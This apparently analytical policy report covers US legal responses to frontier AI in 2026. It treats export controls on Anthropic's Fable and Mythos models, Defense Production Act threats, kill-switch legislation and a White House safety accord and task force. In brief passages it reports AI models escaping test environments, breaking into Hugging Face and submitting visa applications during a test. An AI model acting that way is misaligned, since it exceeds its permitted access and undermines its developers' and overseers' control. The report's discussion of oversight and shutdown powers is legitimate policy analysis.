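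The government's best reply is that foreign users could distill the model, which means collecting enough of its answers to train a copy. Anthropic itself says Chinese laboratories have done this. The essay compares this risk to that of selling programs as object code, the form that a computer runs. The rules exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. Distillation also takes far more questions than one engineer would ask, so it is a better reason to limit suspicious bulk use than to bar every foreigner.

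A user in Paris is outside the United States, so the deemed-export rule does not apply and the government must show that an ordinary export is involved. Copying the weights to a data centre in France would count as one. But if the weights stay on an American server, only the user's question and the model's answer travel between the two countries. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software online.

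Rozenshtein suggests another theory, in which the model's answer is itself the export. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for building certain hacking tools might qualify, but harmless answers such as recipes would not. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not specify any category of answers.

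Rozenshtein, writing on June 15 before the letter was public, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, unlike the Pentagon's case for excluding Anthropic. The Harvard Law Review essay, written once the text was available, calls the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain", though it says sanctions law would have been a weaker basis still. Both pieces nevertheless suggest that the government can probably control the weights, but they doubt that it can control ordinary online use, which accounted for nearly everything the order stopped.

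### How the government lifted the order

Anthropic negotiated. A few weeks earlier, it had filed confidentially to go public at a valuation above $900 billion, and a long court fight over its newest products could have damaged the offering. Wingrove and Metz report that Tom Brown, a co-founder and the chief compute officer, met Lutnick, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction.

On June 26 Lutnick cleared Mythos 5, but not Fable, for more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which dropped the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Mythos 5 was more dangerous than Fable, which had stronger safeguards, but it returned first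 because the government could specify who used it.

A letter of June 30 ended the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Lutnick justified the decision by citing Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

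In its own post, Anthropic says it will give government testers early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic engineers to help them. It will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary, industry-wide security standard. After the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

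The department can reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The law firm, which represented a customer suing over the order, notes that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the requirement and promises no notice, hearing or appeal. The exact terms of the commitments are also undisclosed. If Anthropic held back its next model from government testers, Lutnick could call that a breach and send another letter, so the testing is hardly voluntary for Anthropic.

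Kessler, whose bureau handles such letters, made the same point to the rest of the industry. A congressman asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary order. He answered that developers had now seen the "tools" at the bureau's disposal for restricting a model. Critics had inferred such a threat from the Anthropic case, and his answer came close to confirming it.

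### Congress and the courts

Two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick 12 questions in the June 18 letter. They asked about the legal basis, whether other public models had the same ability, whether the department had tested those models to the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to regain access. They requested answers by June 26, the day of the partial clearance. No written reply from Lutnick is publicly known. Kessler testified about the interagency process and spoke generally about independent assessments, but his remarks did not show that officials had compared Fable with other models.

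Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes legal software, sued over the order in Washington on June 23. The company said Fable was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and asked the court to vacate it, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge ruled on whether online use is an export, and another order could also end before a court hears the argument.

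Congress could settle the question with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on January 12, 2026, five months before Lutnick's letter. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the act would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items over the internet or a cloud service. BIS could then regulate the Paris user's access, provided Fable itself was a controlled item. Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that the House thought existing law did not give BIS this power. The vote is useful but not conclusive evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has.

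The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, but the Senate has not passed it. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* lists it with the Senate Banking Committee. Senator David McCormick introduced a companion bill in December 2025, which went to the same committee.

Meanwhile, on November 16, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, according to its *News and Updates* (2026). The rule aims to stop customers from avoiding the chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. The announcement does not mention online use of finished models, so the rule seems to leave the question about Fable as it was in June.

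### Cyber defenders and the case for acting first

Nearly 150 security specialists signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. The signatories, who included Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Stamos told Axios that it set a precedent against defensive research on American models. Others feared that developers would remove useful abilities to avoid punishment, while Chinese developers and hackers would be under no such pressure.

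The same letter called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", SecurityWeek reported. This weakens both the case for the order and the claim that it did harm, since attackers and defenders alike could use something else. Fable was never much of a security tool, because its classifiers were built to refuse such work. The serious loss was Mythos 5, which the partners had been using for three days. Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected, so the partners could presumably go back to the Mythos Preview they had used since April. The damage to defenders over 18 days was probably modest. Over time, ordinary programmers may lose more from the new classifier's extra refusals.

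In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless (2026) presents the argument for speed. She describes a sweeping suspension, in which the government stops the export first and examines the technical merits afterwards, as the conservative choice when officials believe that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, adds that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

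This argument is strongest for model weights, which a thief can copy once and keep for good. With online access, by contrast, the developer can watch how people use the model, block an account or add a filter. Some harm would still be permanent, such as a successful attack or a distilled copy, and officials who had just heard alarming reports about the NSA's systems had reason to worry about both. A pause of a few days while engineers examined Amazon's report would therefore have been defensible.

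Singling out one company is harder to defend. Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what adversaries can already do and controlling it because it has a dangerous ability at all. On the first test, Anthropic's comparisons count heavily against the order if they are accurate. On the second, GPT-5.5 and other models should have faced the same restriction, yet the government reportedly had no plans to impose it on models with comparable hacking abilities. Sacks denied any connection with Anthropic's earlier disputes, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that denial less convincing by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

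The government could also have protected defenders while keeping the pause. Anthropic knew which organisations had Mythos 5, and Lutnick's letter of June 26 exempted a list of them and their foreign staff. A similar exemption in the first letter would have let those defenders keep using the model while officials investigated Fable.

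## Emergency powers over AI companies

The Commerce Department stretched an export law to stop Fable. The Defense Production Act is more direct, because it lets the president give orders to private companies. Congress passed it during the Korean War with steel mills and tank factories in mind. President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their most powerful models, and in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to get Anthropic's model on the military's terms.

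### The 2023 reporting duty

The act's information-gathering power is in Title VII. In *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden gave the commerce secretary 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious security risk or could easily be modified to do so. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

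Until the Commerce Department defined more exactly which models were covered, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. A company had to disclose its current and planned training, who held the model's weights, how it protected the training and the weights, and the results of tests in which people deliberately tried to make the model do harm. At first, those results had to cover help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and the model's ability to copy itself. Biden's order required companies to report while training was still being planned, whereas California's later law requires a public report when a developer releases a model. The Defense Production Act keeps reports under Biden's order confidential at the company's request, unless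 the president decides that national defence requires disclosure.

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and total power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. The government could therefore see who was able to train a model with 10^26 operations at short notice, whether or not they had announced one.

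In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter whether they expected to cross a threshold in the next six months, and to answer the bureau's follow-up questions within 30 days. The bureau took public comments for a month, so a rule based on a wartime production statute went through the ordinary civilian procedure. It had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. California's legislature adopted the same 10^26 threshold in September 2025.

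### The threat to Anthropic

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth raised the act on February 24, 2026, when he met Dario Amodei about the "any lawful use" clause. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), citing people familiar with the meeting, reported that officials threatened to invoke the act and use Anthropic's software even if the company did not agree. Grantham-Philips's Associated Press explainer, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, cited experts who called such a use unprecedented.

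*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published the day after the meeting, concluded from press coverage that Hegseth probably meant Title I, the act's main power of compulsion. It considered two demands the Pentagon might make: that Anthropic provide Claude without the contractual usage limits, or that it retrain Claude to no longer refuse. Both go much further than Biden's reporting requirement, which Republicans had called overreach.

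By February 27 the administration had apparently dropped the threat and decided instead to exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to Lawfare. As a result, no court had to decide whether the act allowed either demand.

The threat may still have reduced support for the act in Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren said the act was not meant "to extort American companies", and that she and Senator Andy Kim warned that Hegseth would shatter the bipartisan consensus behind it. That consensus matters because the extension in force that February ran only through September 2026, and any later order depends on Congress having renewed the act.

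### Supplying, unlocking or retraining a model

Title I's most familiar power is the priority order, which requires a supplier to fill the government's order before other customers' orders. If a bank and an Army command both wanted the last of a developer's computing capacity for March, the developer would have to serve the Army first. Agencies regularly use this power for defence purchases, including software, and Rozenshtein regards it as well established.

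A priority order could therefore get the Pentagon a model that the developer already sells. It is less useful when a developer keeps its best model off the market, because the Commerce Department's regulations let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied" unless the department directs otherwise.

Under Title I, the president can also make a company accept a contract, and can "allocate" materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper in the Korean War, and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has documented that presidents have barely used it since Korea, so its limits are mostly untested.

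The Pentagon already had Claude but wanted it without two usage limits. The government could argue that this was the same product, with the same weights, and that the statute lets the president change the terms. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the product and that it offers Claude to no one without them, so the Pentagon was demanding a new product. The regulations help Anthropic a little because they let a company refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override that protection too.

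Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favours the government on this question, though he cites the analyst Charlie Bullock, who thought neither side had "a slam dunk". The way the military runs Claude supports the government's position here, because the two limits were only contract terms and removing them would not have changed the software.

Forced retraining is much harder to justify, because a model that behaves differently looks like a different product. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, have interpreted the act as letting the government make a company produce things it does not ordinarily make. Baker replies that if Congress had meant this, it should have said so clearly, and it did not. Courts have also become more sceptical when officials find vast powers in ambiguous laws, and the Supreme Court had recently struck down the core of Trump's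 emergency tariffs on such reasoning. The government's best textual argument is that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that the government wanted authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The FBI had relied on a general procedural statute, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel, so the Pentagon would have a stronger statutory case. The Pentagon would also face a constitutional objection. If a developer's training decisions are editorial choices, an order to remove a model's refusals could force the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression,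 but several justices doubted how far that protection extends.

Because wilful refusal is a crime, a company that received such an order would probably comply under protest and ask a judge within days to suspend it. A lawyer quoted in McCarter & English's *Can the Pentagon force an AI company to loosen its guardrails?* predicted "a raft of downstream litigation" from any action against Anthropic. Officials may not need to win in court, since Baker observes that having a possible power is sometimes enough leverage to negotiate a result. Anthropic refused anyway, but a smaller developer with one large government customer might not.

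### Why sanctions law is a poor fit

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the legal basis for most American sanctions. In a declared emergency, it lets the president restrict dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, so it offers no obvious way to stop an American company from serving American users.

Biden's 2023 order also used this law, relying on an emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. It told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with potential hacking uses, and to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. These rules would require records of who rents computers but would not restrict customers' use of finished models.

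The Berman Amendment, which Congress added to IEEPA in 1988, is an obstacle to blocking a finished model. It denies the president any power under the act to restrict the import or export of "informational materials", such as books, films and news feeds. In 2020 two federal judges relied on the exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. According to the Harvard Law Review essay on Fable, the model and its answers are arguably informational materials too. Legion LegalTech made the same argument in its short-lived lawsuit over the June order.

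The government could reply that the exemption covers only works that already exist, and a chatbot's answer does not exist until someone asks for it. The Treasury, which administers sanctions, has long read the exemption this way, and its Russia sanctions already restrict some cloud-based services. The Treasury's reading might support a ban on writing custom hacking code for foreign customers, but it would be a weak basis for cutting foreigners off from a general-purpose model that mostly produces summaries, translations and ordinary software.

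Officials would also need a suitable emergency. The essay considers the one Trump declared in 2019 over foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information technology. But that order was designed for imports and has agencies identify particular countries or people as adversaries, so it would fit badly with a ban on every foreign user, including those in allied countries. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, so it could not easily have acted as Commerce did in June.

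### Amodei's plan

On November 30, 2026, five months after the government let Fable return, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that Congress give the government the power to block models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes his five principles as an early outline for legislation and rejects a general pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would examine frontier models for risks involving biology, cybersecurity and loss of human control. If a model posed an "unacceptable risk to the public", the government could block its release and could also stop the company from training it or using it internally. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's condition that such decisions follow a "well-defined administrative process"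 to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In June, Anthropic had lost two models because of a letter that gave no reasons.

The plan goes further than the company's earlier proposals. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government stop or discourage the release of models that could well cause a catastrophe, and warned against overly broad regulatory power. By November, Amodei was prepared to let officials intervene during training, when outsiders would have more trouble noticing a mistaken order because no customer would be missing a product.

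A separate provision would require a developer that has trained a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. The wait would apply automatically, without officials first having to find that the particular model was dangerous. The reported time limit does not apply to a block on an unsafe model, which might last until the developer had fixed the problem. A statute would therefore still have to settle when a block expires, who must justify extending it and how soon a court can hear an appeal.

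It would also have to deal with models already on sale. Amodei's wording covers blocking a release, but Fable had been public for three days when Commerce acted. If the power ended at release, officials who learned of a serious flaw a day later would have to use the export rules again.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and the Frontier Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The homeland security secretary could order developers to use that ability after consulting the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require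 Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

Descriptions differ on what would trigger the bill's emergency powers. The Reuters report *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) quotes the term "loss-of-control scenario", meaning that a model has taken a risky action its developer did not intend. Lieu's office describes a power over systems capable of causing catastrophic harm, while Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes orders issued when a deployed model causes such harm. This difference would have decided whether the bill applied in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was still testing its models internally. Under the Reuters description, the bill would not have applied to Fable, because officials in that case feared that people would misuse the model, not that it would act on its own.

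Under the bill, a company that defies an emergency shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a qualifying model. At the maximum rate, a company at that threshold would lose a year's revenue from the model in 25 days. The Defense Production Act's maximum fine is $10,000, although it also allows up to a year in prison.

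Duration and review matter more here than in Amodei's plan, because an emergency order takes effect before anyone has debated it. Without an expiry date in the statute, an order would last until the secretary lifted it or a judge set it aside. A developer could normally challenge an order under the Administrative Procedure Act, but judges tend to defer to officials on urgent security questions, and a shutdown might ruin a product before the first hearing. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that lawmakers have left dangerously unclear who would shut off what, and when that would be justified.

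Lieu and Moran would require developers to keep the ability to disable their systems. But Anthropic cannot reach the Claude models that run on classified networks, and a June presidential memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system the military depends on. Congress would have to exempt the military's copies or give someone inside the government the ability to shut them down.

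The Center for American Progress describes the Kill Switch Act and the Frontier Act, another bill introduced by August 2026, as early attempts to address the same problems. It says such laws should limit the power to stop a model as well as grant it. Any restriction should be temporary, the government should have to disclose it, the company should be able to challenge it in court, and Congress should perhaps be able to override it. These safeguards would apply whichever legal authority officials used. Otherwise, officials could avoid the limits on a new power by having the Commerce Department send a letter under the export rules.

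### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who had defended the June order against Anthropic, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, often to keep out competitors. In September, Sacks had told the leading developers to slow down if they wished, without asking for anything in return, and had argued that product liability should discipline them instead of an approval regime (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026).

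The charge of regulatory capture has some substance. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for licensed testers and wait months more easily than a challenger that has just reached the frontier. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips for China and a crackdown on distillation, which would hurt some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that the company's support for regulation gets it accused of capture.

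His main reply is that voluntary restraint fails if even one company defects. Anthropic's own conduct illustrates the difficulty, since a company that slows down first lets its rivals catch up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's voluntary wait before using a new model to improve the next is only 14 days, far shorter than the period he wants in law.

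The plan's details also answer part of the objection. Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter post *AI* that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. Evaluators would work inside the laboratories, as bank supervisors do in banks, with access like an employee's. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, which a company trying to write its own rules would be unlikely to request. The existing secret framework looks more vulnerable to capture, because the leading developers commented on its draft while smaller firms could not read it.

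Product liability would do less than Sacks suggests. If lawyers can trace an attack on a bank to a developer's model, a court can make the developer pay for the damage, and that prospect may make the company more careful. But liability cannot stop a release beforehand, and no company could compensate the victims of an engineered epidemic.

Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump foolish for denying that AI needs regulation but insists that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. His position seems the better response to the risk of regulatory capture. Congress can adopt Amodei's idea of a blocking power but write the thresholds, deadlines and appeals itself, after hearing from companies that would bear the costs.

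*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic, though leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft called for their own limits around the same time. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but to enact a law they would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans, having seen the consequences of inaction, might work with Democrats on a safety law.

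## An intelligence chief in charge of AI policy

In autumn 2026, with no federal statute on frontier models, the White House made a voluntary agreement with six companies and created a task force to follow up on it. President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. A civilian regulator would normally do much of the task force's work, such as arranging audits and collecting reports of accidents.

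### The accord of September 29

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of six companies: Elon Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Sundar Pichai for Google. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign. Trump calls all AI "super intelligence", and he ordered federal agencies to use the term the day he signed the accord.

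The accord consists of one page of text and one of signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news-agency report that quotes the text at length, describes "four layers of controls and audits". The first layer is a company's internal controls, which monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. These controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and so does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors receives all the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems found.

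The clause about breaking into systems followed a series of accidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the clause to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had reached beyond their test environments. Because the accord applies during training, it could cover an accident like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which the government's unpublished testing framework would have missed.

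The design resembles American accounting law. After the fraud at the energy company Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened the rules on listed companies' internal controls, outside auditors and independent audit committees. The act also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, created a board to inspect auditors, and made knowingly certifying false accounts a crime for which executives can go to prison. The accord has no equivalent to these last three measures.

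Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises this gap. The accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then approve them, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but her reading of the text is correct.

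The accord also includes no commitment to give the auditors' findings to the government or the public. Illinois, by contrast, will require developers to publish a redacted audit report each year from 2028.

The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Zuckerberg called the accord a start that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei stressed it was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duty, though it states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

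### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on October 4. Clayton chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law; and Scott Kupor, director of the federal Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

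Clayton has much more experience regulating companies than working in intelligence. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the civilian agency that regulates American financial markets, from 2017 to 2020, and took over the intelligence post only in the summer of 2026. He is now in charge of AI policy, but without the statute and staff he had at the SEC.

The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted the next day that Trump had not said what powers the force would have. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that it would assess the technology's risks and opportunities while preventing overregulation that stifles innovation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The force had 120 days to report. Many regulators have to weigh safety against economic cost, and Congress told the SEC to consider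 competition and efficiency as well as investor protection. But the force announced that one of its aims was to prevent too much regulation before it had studied the risks.

The 120 days began when the force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, and they end on February 12, 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss any new laws or rules. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took charge of a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

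Its first case involved an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. That week the four leaders warned all AI companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action would "not be tolerated", but they did not say what the penalty would be.

### Relying on existing law

Gold (2026) writes in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the force is focusing on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Its members have considerable powers in their own departments. Michael's department can exclude a supplier, as it did with Anthropic, and Ferguson's commission can sue companies that deceive consumers.

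The FTC's power could turn some of the accord's promises into legal obligations. If a developer falsely advertised that an independent firm had audited its safety controls, the FTC could treat the claim as a deceptive practice. It would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choice. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order lasting up to 20 years and seek fines if the company violates it. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order.

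This power depends on what a company tells the public. A developer that hired a weak auditor but made no public claims about the audit would be difficult to sue. The law on deception also doesn't set a minimum standard for controls, since a company can be honest about having poor ones.

### The December and January deadlines

The accord gave no dates. On December 3, after a meeting with the force, the companies agreed to dates, which the White House posted on X. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) names the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk had signed in September for xAI, which SpaceX owns.

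By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the auditor requirement by signing a contract on December 31, before the auditor has examined any model.

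In early December no deadline had passed and the six companies had made the same promises, but some had less to do than others. OpenAI has had a safety committee on its board since 2024 and might meet the January commitment by scheduling a meeting. California already requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use outside evaluators, and those developers can reuse much of that work. The audit is probably the biggest addition, because the outside tests that developers have arranged so far mostly examine a model's abilities, while an auditor would also check whether the company follows its own procedures.

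### The force and an ordinary regulator

The SEC is a useful comparison because Clayton ran it and because it oversees the kind of audits the accord resembles.

| | SEC | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Acts of Congress | Presidential announcement and its own charter |
| Rules | Published in draft and open to comment | Voluntary accord, with deadlines posted on X |
| Enforcement | Can investigate, demand documents, sue and seek fines | None of its own; depends on its members' agencies |
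| Appeals | Federal courts | None of its own; a company can challenge a member agency's formal action |
| Oversight by Congress | Senate confirms commissioners; finance committees oversee them | Senate confirmed Clayton as intelligence chief; several committees oversee different members |

The force has no formal power, which protects companies from fines for breaking the accord but also leaves them without a decision to appeal. A company under SEC investigation can at least read the rule it is accused of breaking. If Clayton phoned a chief executive to ask for a stricter auditor, the company could refuse, but it would have to consider whether refusing might hurt its business with the Pentagon.

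A private regulator might eventually take over some of this work. Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers already have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for its members and disciplines them. The SEC oversees it, approving most of its rules and hearing appeals against its penalties. Without a statutory regulator above it, an AI equivalent would leave the largest developers to judge themselves. They would also judge their smaller competitors if membership became a condition of government contracts.

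### What intelligence agencies may do at home

American law keeps intelligence agencies away from ordinary policing. The National Security Act of 1947 gives the CIA no police, subpoena or law-enforcement powers and no internal-security functions. In the 1970s, a Senate committee led by Frank Church found that the CIA and NSA had spied on Americans, including political activists. Congress responded in 1978 with a law that generally requires a special court to approve foreign-intelligence wiretaps inside the country.

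Congress created Clayton's office in 2004 to coordinate the intelligence agencies after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The director sets the agencies' priorities and shapes their budgets, but the law gives him no power to inspect, fine or license private companies. It does not forbid him to chair a White House committee on AI, so the legal limits mainly concern the information he receives and what his agencies do with it.

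Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, contains many of those limits. It lets intelligence agencies collect, keep or share information about "United States persons" only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The term covers American corporations unless a foreign government directs and controls them, so all six signatories qualify. The permitted categories include information that the person consents to give. A voluntary reporting system can therefore lawfully give the agencies facts about an American developer that they would struggle to justify collecting in secret.

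A developer's consent is less convincing when officials have warned that they will not tolerate silence, and it does not clearly cover the developer's customers. A report on a jailbreak might include the conversations in which users achieved it, and many of those users would be Americans with privacy rights. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 probably limits what a chatbot company can volunteer to the government from those conversations, with exceptions for emergencies and for protecting the company's service. The safest reporting system would collect a description of the attack without the user's name or unrelated messages.

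### Skills, secrets and speed

The best reason to involve Clayton is that some AI risks are foreign-intelligence problems. A civilian auditor can check whether a developer secures its model weights, but Clayton's agencies are more likely to know that a foreign service is trying to bribe an employee. Daws reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations wants the force to consider US-China dialogue and the security of open models. Both require knowledge of foreign developers that the FTC does not have.

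Intelligence agencies also employ people who can test a model's hacking ability. That is a better reason to give the agencies a part in testing than to put their coordinator in charge of the whole policy. The force's four leaders are lawyers and businessmen who would have to borrow technical staff anyway, and they could borrow some from CAISI.

The force has moved quickly. The first deadlines fall just over three months after the accord, while New York's RAISE Act takes more than a year to go from signature to enforcement. But the New York law will carry fines, and the force has so far produced only promises, most of which the companies could have carried out without it. Gold reports that Clayton, the chairman, has received mostly positive reviews in Washington, and quotes a description of him as "hyper-competent". Nothing in the arrangement ensures that his successor will also be capable.

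### Secrecy and mixed loyalties

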